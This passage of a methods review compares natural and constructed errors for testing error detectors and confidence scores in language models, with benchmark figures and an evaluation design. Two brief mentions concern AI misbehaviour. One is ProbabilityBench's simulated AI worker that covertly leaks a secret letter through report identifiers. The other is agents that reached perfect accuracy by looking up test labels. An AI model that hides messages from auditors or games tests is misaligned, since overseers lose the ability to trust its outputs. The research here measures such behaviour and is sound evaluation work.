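The best method differs between natural and induced errors, for both hallucinations and omissions. ALTI scores highest on induced hallucinations but 0.05 below the best method on natural ones, and XNLI scores highest on induced omissions but 0.12 below the best method on natural ones. Dale and colleagues conclude that findings from perturbed models are unlikely to transfer to natural errors.

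The rest of the ranking is more stable than this conclusion suggests. The rank correlation between the natural and induced columns is 0.65 for hallucinations and 0.81 for omissions, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Dale and colleagues also compared subsets with the same number of translations for each combination of error type, text source and translation direction. In these subsets, the correlation for hallucinations rises to 0.95, and sequence log-probability and ALTI account for all of the change in order. The correlation for omissions falls to 0.67. These correlations are rough because they cover only eight methods, but they suggest that induced errors are more useful for identifying weak methods than for picking the best one.

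The way Dale and colleagues induced the errors probably explains much of the swap. ALTI measures how much a translation depends on the source, and the perturbation directly weakens that dependence. Dale and colleagues also chose the factor of 0.3 so that the average log-probability would match that of reference translations, which probably makes sequence log-probability less informative. Other constructed sets can also favour or handicap a method if the construction acts on the quantity the method measures.

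The natural translations aren't a neutral sample either. Errors were rare, so Dale and colleagues used several detectors, including most of those in the table, to find suspicious translations. They drew only 747 of the 2,865 selected translations uniformly at random.

Scores can also differ greatly between two sets of natural errors. When Dale and colleagues tested detection of hallucinations and omissions together, XNLI averaged 0.79 for languages with plenty of training data and 0.52 for languages with little. Sequence log-probability hardly changed, at 0.69 and 0.67. We therefore can't attribute a difference between constructed and natural results to the construction unless the two sets are alike in other respects.

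Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, report a case in which the same detector won on both kinds of error. The task is to turn a verbal planning problem into a mathematical model and a program that solves it. Li and colleagues call each such solution an artifact, and their benchmark has three parts:

- 484 clean artifacts that experts had validated.
- 1,266 artifacts with one injected error each.
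- 6,292 natural artifacts, which 13 language models produced from the same 484 problems.

OptArgus divides the work of checking an artifact among several specialized agents, while the detector it was compared with makes a single pass. On injected errors, OptArgus's first diagnosis was in the right broad category 76.7% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the single-pass detector. On natural artifacts, its F1 score for detecting whether anything was wrong was 0.617, compared with 0.521. It also left 85.3% of the clean artifacts unflagged, compared with 48.3%.

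Two detectors provide little evidence about rankings, since the same one would rank first on both injected and natural errors half the time even if the two sets of results were unrelated. The results also can't show whether a score transfers, because the injected set tests whether a detector identifies the right error, while the natural set tests whether it detects that there is an error.

The F1 scores on natural errors are hard to judge without a baseline. Experts found variable errors in 1,126 artifacts, implementation errors in 675, constraint errors in 571 and objective errors in 92. An artifact can have several kinds of error, so between 18% and 39% of artifacts contained at least one. Flagging every artifact would give an F1 between 0.30 and 0.56, and the single-pass detector may be no better than that.

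An injected set can also misrepresent the mix of natural errors. Li and colleagues' taxonomy has 83 types of error, 18 of which concern the objective. Objective errors would make up 22% of a set with equal numbers of each type, but they account for less than 4% of the category labels on natural artifacts.

### Can a detector learn from constructed errors?

Lin and colleagues provide the most direct test of this, using their benchmark of peer reviews with injected false claims. They trained a detector based on Qwen3-32B only on injected errors in reviews from ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Separately, two experts read 1,161 unedited reviews from NeurIPS 2024, another machine-learning conference, and found 20 with false claims. The experts didn't see any detector's output, so their labels don't favour errors that detectors find easily.

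| Detector | Errors found (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on injected errors | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on injected errors | 16 | 264 | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 | 376 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 | 3 | 85% |

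The trained Qwen3-32B found every error, but it also flagged 252 sound reviews, a false-positive rate of 22.1%. About one in 14 of its 272 flags was a real error. It would still save a human checker work, because they could skip the other 889 reviews.

Twenty cases are too few to establish how many errors the detector would miss. The 95% interval for a perfect result on 20 cases runs from 83% to 100%. Claude Opus 4.7's result of 17 out of 20 has an interval from 62% to 97%, so the difference between the two results could be due to chance. The false-alarm rates are much more reliable because each is based on 1,141 reviews.

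Training on injected errors seems to have helped with natural ones, mainly by reducing false alarms. Qwen3-32B's false alarms fell from 337 to 252 after training, and the smaller Qwen model shows the same pattern. The evidence that training helps Qwen3-32B find more errors is weaker. The untrained model had already found 19 of the 20, so that evidence consists of one review. Claude Opus 4.7, without this training, found three fewer errors than the trained Qwen3-32B but raised 249 fewer false alarms.

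Lin and colleagues also tested the ICLR-trained detector on injected errors in NeurIPS reviews, which allows a rough comparison. The detector found 85% of the corrupted reviews, and its precision and accuracy imply a false-positive rate of about 13%. If its yes-or-no output is treated as a score, its AUROC is 0.86 on injected errors and 0.89 on natural ones. The ability to separate sound reviews from flawed ones seems to have carried over to natural errors, but the threshold did not, since the detector flagged more reviews of both kinds in the natural set. One possible reason is that the sound reviews in the injected set had passed a filter for agreement with the conference's final assessment, whereas those in the natural set had not.

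Lin and colleagues also ran their detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews, manually inspected 200 of its flags, and confirmed 11 as genuine errors. One reviewer wrote that a paper used the language model Phi-3 when it had used Phi-2, and another said that a method minimized a quantity that it maximized. These errors closely resemble injected ones, partly because a detector trained on injected errors selected them. Some of the false alarms came from reviewers repeating exaggerated claims from the papers.

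All these natural errors come from reviews that Lin and colleagues describe as human-written. A reviewer's slip, such as misremembering a name, may resemble a small edit more closely than a language model's errors do. The result shows transfer from constructed to natural errors, but it doesn't directly show that a detector trained this way would find errors in a model's responses.

A detector trained on constructed errors may also learn to recognize traces of the construction. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, tested for this in a detector of translation errors from Sinhala to English. They corrupted correct English translations in five ways, such as swapping names, changing numbers and replacing words with their opposites. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.970 on corrupted sentences whose sources were not in its training data. When they removed the Sinhala source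 or replaced it with the source of another sentence, AUROC fell to chance.

All the corruptions were edits to the English text, so a detector that relied on awkward English should have kept working without the source. The control is most convincing when researchers also train a new detector on the English alone, because a detector trained on pairs might fail only because its training inputs always included a source. The same check would suit instruction-following. If a probe still separates correct from wrong responses when the prompt omits the instruction, it must be using something other than whether the response follows the instruction.

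The detector achieved an AUROC of 0.970 on synthetic errors, but natural errors may differ in kind, so this result doesn't show that the detector works on them. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke cite an earlier taxonomy of translation hallucinations that includes oscillatory ones, in which the output repeats itself, but none of their five corruptions is designed to produce these. They also kept randomly generated variants only if these differed enough from the original, which discarded many subtle changes and left 11,388 of 31,768 variants.

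They also ran the detector on the output of eight translation systems, and the share it flagged varied by an order of magnitude. The output wasn't labeled, so a high share could mean that a system makes many errors or that its style sets off the detector.

### Are natural errors too rare to label?

Researchers usually defend constructed errors by arguing that natural ones are too rare or take too much work to find. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, lacked enough examples of hallucination, so they took 468 generated texts from travel services, treated them all as correct, and had GPT-4o add false statements. Lin and colleagues argue that errors in peer reviews are sparse and take expertise to identify, so labelling them on a large scale is too laborious.

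If a share π of responses is wrong, finding m errors requires labelling about m/π responses. The total labelling effort therefore depends on the error rate and the effort per response, both of which vary widely.

| Material | Share wrong | Responses labelled per error | Who labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews (Lin and colleagues) | 1.7% | 58 | Experts who compare each review with the paper |
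| GPT-5 on IFEval | 4.1% | 24 | A program |
| Optimization artifacts (Li and colleagues) | 18–39% | 2.6–5.6 | Operations-research experts |
| Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth | 57% | 1.8 | Human annotators |

The defence is strongest for peer reviews, where errors are rare and checking each review takes an expert. It is much weaker for optimization problems. Labelling them also takes experts, but Li and colleagues had experts label all 6,292 natural artifacts, nearly five times the number they constructed.

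Testing a method may not require many errors, even when errors are rare. By the standard-error formula for AUROC, about 55 wrong responses are enough to estimate an AUROC of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.03, if there are plenty of correct ones. An AUROC near chance requires about 95. At the error rate in Lin and colleagues' sample, finding 55 errors would mean reading about 3,200 reviews, which is expensive but possible, since it is less than three times as many as their two experts read. Separate estimates for each type or severity of error would require several times as many reviews.

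Training a detector usually takes many more examples than testing one. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, for instance, trained on more than 10,000 sentence pairs, about half of them corrupted. At an error rate of 1.7%, finding 5,000 natural errors would require labelling about 290,000 responses. The scarcity of natural errors is therefore a good reason to train on constructed errors, but a weaker reason to test only on them.

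Researchers can reduce the labeling work by using a detector to choose which responses to label. Checking only the 272 reviews that Lin and colleagues' detector flagged would have found the same 20 errors at about 14 reviews per error instead of 58. But a test set collected this way contains no errors that the detector missed, so researchers can't use it to measure how many the detector misses. Dale and colleagues reduced this problem by including a random sample and recording how they had selected each translation.

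Researchers may also assume, without checking, that errors are rare. Jing and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the faithfulness of 1,393 sentences that they had treated as correct, and it gave 6.8% of them the lowest score. They attribute these low scores mainly to sentences that were incomplete out of context. People could have checked those 95 or so sentences for natural errors with little effort.

Labelling responses to verifiable instructions takes almost no effort, so the only obstacle to collecting natural errors is their rarity. Sampling ten GPT-5 responses per IFEval prompt instead of one would raise the number of wrong responses from about 22 to about 220. Many of these would be repeated failures on the same few prompts, so they would provide less information than 220 independent errors. Weaker models fail on more prompts, but their errors may differ from those of the model being tested.

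## How can one evaluation combine control and realism?

A designer can control the task, the conditions or the later selection of responses while letting the model write its own answers rather than constructing them for it.

### Controlling the task

If a task has only one acceptable answer, a program can label whatever the model writes. SALT, the benchmark in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026), automatically generates tasks of this kind, such as multiplying matrices or writing out the complement of a DNA sequence. It can produce any number of new items. The answers are long, and the six main tasks contain over 50,000 separately labelled units. A unit can be an atom, such as one entry of a matrix, or a line, such as a row. It counts as correct only if it matches the unit at the same position in the known answer.

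An AUROC over all units can be high just because a model is more confident on easy problems than on hard ones. Amit and colleagues therefore also compare units only with others in the same answer. This within-answer AUROC for atoms was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many of the more than 50 models they tested, so confidence scores gave little help in finding the wrong entries in a matrix. When all answers were pooled, lines were significantly easier to rank than atoms.

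The position rule may explain part of the weak result for atoms. Suppose a model writes the complement of 100 nucleotides but skips the 40th. Every later unit is then out of place and matches only by chance, about one time in four, so the program marks some 45 units wrong because of one omission. There is no reason to expect the model's confidence to be lower for those units, so the rule pulls AUROC towards 0.5. Amit and colleagues tried realigning the sequences and found that it affected certain tasks, but they kept the position rule as more realistic.

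They also compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they reasoned before answering. In relative terms, reasoning raised the share of correct units by 78.2% and reduced calibration error by 60.8%, but lowered AUROC by 23.3%, enough to take an AUROC of 0.80 down to about 0.61. Amit and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models worse at distinguishing their own errors. However, reasoning may lower AUROC because it removes mostly obvious errors, leaving ones that are harder to detect. The confidence scores also cover only the final answer. Once a model has worked out a result, it can easily copy it down whether or not it is right, so the probabilities of the copied tokens carry little information about correctness.

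Confidence scores based on token probabilities did better than verbalized confidence, and the sum of log-probabilities ranked units best. Length could contribute to this result, because a five-digit matrix entry usually has more tokens than a two-digit one and is probably harder to compute. A length-only baseline is therefore still necessary.

This control makes the tasks look little like ordinary requests, such as writing a résumé, which have no single correct wording. The ranking of confidence scores on SALT's lines correlated at 0.68 with their ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition, but only weakly with their ranking on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions.

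Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, control the probability of an outcome as well as its label. They simulate three worlds, one of which is an audit of an AI worker that may be leaking a secret letter. The worker files reports under random 16-letter identifiers. Half the time, it replaces the letter at a set position (the 13th for an error report) with the secret one. The tested model reads a memo that gives the identifier and a range of m letters containing the secret, then estimates the probability of a leak. If the letter at the set position is in the range, the exact probability is

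$$P(\text{leak}) = \frac{1/m}{1/m + 1/26} = \frac{26}{26 + m},$$

since a leaked letter is equally likely to be any of the m letters and a random one any of 26. If the letter is outside the range, the probability is 0. In one of the memos, the range is a to h and the 13th letter is h, so the answer is 26/34, or 0.765.

Widening the range makes the outcome less certain and changes almost nothing else in the memo. The lowest error rate that any predictor could achieve, called the Bayes error, is 1.9% when the memo gives the exact letter, 7.4% with a range of four letters and 14.5% with eight. Because the true probability p is known, Dai and colleagues can score a stated probability q by its KL divergence from p:

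$$\mathrm{KL} = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

For the memo above, an estimate of 0.70 has a divergence of 0.01, and an estimate of 0.95 has a divergence of 0.20. The score doesn't depend on whether a leak occurred in that case.

Dai and colleagues tested 16 models with 25 labelled memos in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest mean divergence on simulated peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the audit and credit risk. More examples didn't always help. Raising the number of peer-review memos from 0 to 50 lowered the mean divergence of Jev, a model built for such decisions, from 0.248 to 0.203, but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411.

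These scores depend on both how well a model learns a rule and how well it expresses uncertainty. The memos don't state how outcomes arise, so even an ideal reasoner would not reach a divergence of zero from 25 examples. ProbabilityBench also tests forecasts about a described case, so its results don't show whether a model could find an error in its own writing.

Verifiable instructions let a tester get close to an exact probability without simulating a world. If the tester samples 100 responses to a prompt and checks each one with a program, the share that pass estimates the model's chance of success with a standard error of at most 0.05. This estimate is a suitable target for methods such as semantic entropy, which score the prompt rather than a particular response.

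### Making real errors more likely

PsiloQA, a semi-natural set of factual questions, raises the error rate by withholding information. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, had GPT-4o write questions and reference answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages, then gave 24 models the questions without the passages. GPT-4o compared each answer with the passage and the reference, and marked any words that conflicted with them. Roughly four in five of the 70,000 answers contain a marked error, and the labelling cost an estimated $535.

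To check GPT-4o's labels, three people marked errors in 100 of the English answers. Their combined marks overlapped with GPT-4o's by 71.0%, while pairs of annotators overlapped by 76.8% on average. GPT-4o's labels therefore seem nearly as consistent as human ones in English, but this check doesn't cover the other 13 languages.

Errors induced this way can help train a detector. Rykov and colleagues trained the same small model on PsiloQA's English answers and on the human-annotated question-answering part of RAGTruth, then tested both versions on Mu-SHROOM, a third dataset, which contains natural errors. Average precision, which summarizes how well a detector ranks wrong characters above correct ones, was 70.2% after training on PsiloQA and 46.5% after training on RAGTruth. The gap is partly due to size, since PsiloQA has nearly 23,000 English answers and that part of RAGTruth has about 5,000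 for training. PsiloQA's answers also come from the same models as Mu-SHROOM's, so the detector may have benefited from training on similar text.

PsiloQA does not preserve the natural mix of errors, because a model without the passage fails mostly for lack of a fact. Rykov and colleagues acknowledge that some types of error may be underrepresented. For this reason, *Mycelium* cautions against treating semi-natural sets as unbiased samples of a task.

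A tester can make instruction-following prompts harder by adding constraints. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spread one to three verifiable constraints over conversations of four to ten user turns and checked the final response. The average pass rate of 14 models fell from 33.4% with one constraint to 12.5% with three, but the share of individual constraints that models met stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%. Extra constraints produced more failed responses without making each constraint harder to meet, so the individual errors may change little. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model had satisfied every constraint in at least one of eight attempts, which excludes prompts that no response could satisfy.

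An evaluation can also edit a response in progress. In SALT's DNA task, Amit and colleagues corrupted or repaired earlier parts of a model's answer and had the model write the next unit. Corruption reduced accuracy more than repair improved it. The model makes any new error itself, but after text that it didn't entirely write.

### Grading and matching natural errors

A tester can also generate responses without manipulating the conditions, then sort the errors by severity. *Mycelium* lists existing datasets with severity labels, including RAGTruth, which separates evident from subtle errors, and WikiBio-GPT3, which separates minor from major inaccuracies.

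The correct and wrong responses may still differ in length and quality. Matching them on these properties removes the differences, but each added property multiplies the number of groups. For example, three length ranges, three quality levels and two severity levels divide 400 wrong responses into 18 groups of about 22 on average.

Weighting wastes fewer responses than discarding the unmatched ones. The tester gives each wrong response a weight equal to its group's share of the correct responses divided by the group's share of the wrong ones. Suppose the shortest length range contains 50% of the correct responses but 20% of the wrong ones, the middle range 35% and 30%, and the longest 15% and 50%. The weights are then 2.5, 1.17 and 0.3. Unequal weights reduce precision. The effective number of wrong responses is

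$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2},$$

or about 59 for every 100 collected. All the correct responses remain in use.

The tester should calculate the weights separately at each severity level. A blatant error may lower a judge's quality rating, so a single set of weights for all errors could give blatant ones too little influence. This approach needs enough natural errors at every level, and no weighting can correct for properties that nobody measured.

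### A worked design

A full evaluation can include natural and constructed errors, both in the tested model's own responses and in responses supplied to it. Suppose every prompt requires a specific number of items, such as placeholders or bullet points, and that number is always at least five. An error is slight if the response's count is off by up to 20% of the required number, and severe if it is off by more.

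| | Natural errors | Constructed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Own responses | M answers the prompts, and some responses fail | M rewrites its own correct responses so that they fail by a set amount |
| Supplied responses | Other models answer the same prompts | Those models rewrite their own correct responses in the same way |

Each of the four cells contains 400 correct responses, 400 with slight errors and 400 with severe errors, for a total of 4,800. In the constructed cells, the correct responses are also rewritten, in a way that keeps them correct. The checking program labels every response, and the tester discards any rewrite that misses its intended count. All responses appear in M's turn of the conversation, so that M's own responses and the supplied ones have the same position in the prompt.

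Each constructed error should match the size of a natural one. If M wrote seven placeholders where a prompt asked for ten, the constructed version for that prompt should also have seven. Otherwise, the natural severe errors might mostly miss the requested number by 30% and the constructed ones by 80%, and the comparison would be unfair even within one severity level.

Natural severe errors will probably be the hardest to collect. If M fails 20% of the prompts and 30% of those failures are severe, finding 400 severe errors takes about 6,700 responses. Sampling each prompt many times is an easy way to get them, but repeated failures on one prompt tend to get similar scores. If the 400 errors come in groups of four per prompt, and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much information as 210 independent errors. New prompts therefore add more information than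 extra samples from the same prompts.

With 400 independent responses per class, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02. Halving that error takes 1,600 responses per class, or 19,200 in total.

The tester also runs three baselines, which score a response only by its length, its judged quality or the model that wrote it. In Heo and colleagues' Realistic set, ranking responses only by how often their writer was correct gives an AUROC of 0.56, calculated from the published shares of correct and wrong responses from each model. That figure is slightly optimistic because the ranking uses the same labels, but it is higher than the averages for verbalized confidence (0.50) and normalized p(true) (0.53) on that set. In the design above, M's own responses all have the same writer, so this baseline scores exactly 0.5. For supplied responses, the tester can keep it at 0.5 by taking equal numbers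 of correct and wrong responses from every writer.

### Comparing predicted and observed AUROC

The constructed results predict what a method should score on natural errors if severity is the only relevant difference. The prediction is the average of the constructed AUROCs, weighted by how common each severity level is among M's natural errors. The shares must come from M's original failures, before the tester selected 400 of each kind. Suppose 70% were slight and 30% severe, and a method gets these results on M's own responses:

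| | Slight errors | Severe errors | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Natural | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

The observed AUROC is 0.08 below the prediction. The difference has a standard error of at most about 0.03, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The mix of severity levels can't explain the gap either, since the method does worse on natural errors at both levels. Checking each level separately also reveals mismatches that could cancel out in the overall AUROC, as when constructed errors are too easy at one level and too hard at the other.

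The simplest check is whether the method can tell the correct rewrites from their originals. The tester can then compare the baselines on the natural and constructed cells. A length-only AUROC of 0.50 on constructed errors and 0.40 on natural ones would suggest that length accounts for some of the gap.

If neither check explains the gap, the next step is to compare it with the gap on the supplied responses. A similar gap there would suggest that natural errors differ from constructed ones regardless of their source. A much larger gap on M's own responses would suggest that M has particular trouble detecting its own mistakes. Comparing the two gaps involves four AUROCs, so the standard error of their difference is about 0.04 with 400 responses per class. The gaps would need to differ by about 0.08 to stand out from chance, which is the main reason to collect 1,600 responses per class.

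The prediction assumes a fixed method, so the tester must train a linear probe once, on separate constructed responses, and use it in every cell. Methods that score only the prompt still need the repeated-sampling test described earlier.

### Keeping the test current

Evaluations designed to stay challenging for years now saturate within months, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). When a benchmark saturates, the tested model makes too few errors for researchers to evaluate an uncertainty estimation method. IFEval has reached this point for the best models, but its harder successors have not.

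One successor, IFBench, has 58 new types of verifiable constraint and, according to *Experience is the Best Teacher* (2026), 294 prompts. Its top reported score hardly changed in half a year. Ai2, the institute that released IFBench, reported 82.9% in May 2026, and Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*, showed 83.3% in November. ComplexIF is harder still. The table shows how many natural errors the best reported model would produce on each benchmark.

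| Benchmark | Prompts | Best reported pass rate | Failures with one response per prompt | Responses per prompt for 400 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | 95.9% (GPT-5) | 22 | 18 |
| IFBench | 294 | 83.3% (Grok 4.3) | 49 | 8 |
| ComplexIF, verifiable tasks | 1,245 | 48.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 642 | 1 |

The choice of model matters as much as the choice of benchmark. In Ai2's figures, the leading Claude models scored only 54.3% to 58.6% on IFBench, although one of them was near the top of Artificial Analysis's general index. At those scores, one response per prompt would give more than 120 failures for each model.

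Other successors are harder to use for this purpose. *LIFT* (2026) describes two, AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints, that rely on expert-written criteria, up to 40 per prompt. Many such criteria need a language model as the judge. When Xu and colleagues had three judges score the same responses against criteria of this kind, the ranking of models barely changed, but agreement on individual criteria was only moderate after correcting for chance. These disagreements would directly affect AUROC, which depends on individual labels.

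Test items can also leak into training data. If a model has learned correct responses to some prompts, it tends to repeat them with high confidence, which makes an uncertainty method look better than it is. Suppose a method has an AUROC of 0.60 on new prompts. If 20% of the correct responses come from memorized prompts and rank above every wrong response in confidence, the overall AUROC rises to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.68.

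When the best achievable accuracy is known, a higher score can reveal leakage. Dai and colleagues gave some agents access to the test labels, and these agents could reach perfect accuracy, often by looking up the answers. That is higher than any predictor could average using the memos alone. When scored against the true probabilities, the same predictions had an average accuracy below the best achievable level.

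IFEval has no such limit, so the tester has to compare old prompts with fresh ones. Dong and colleagues wrote ten variants of each IFEval prompt, and GPT-5 passed all ten for about 78% of the original items. It therefore made at least one natural error on about 117 items, compared with 22 failures on the original prompts. This drop isn't evidence of leakage, because a model that passed each variant independently 95.9% of the time would pass all ten only 66% of the time. A better check is whether accuracy and AUROC are lower on single fresh prompts than on the originals.

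New topics and numbers help only if models haven't already been trained on the constraints. ComplexIF takes 54 of its constraint types from IFBench, so a model trained on IFBench's constraints would have an advantage on both benchmarks. A benchmark that releases its generator but keeps some constraint types private is harder to train for. Each new version will contain a different mix of errors, so keeping a fixed set of supplied responses across versions lets testers separate changes in a method from changes in the test.
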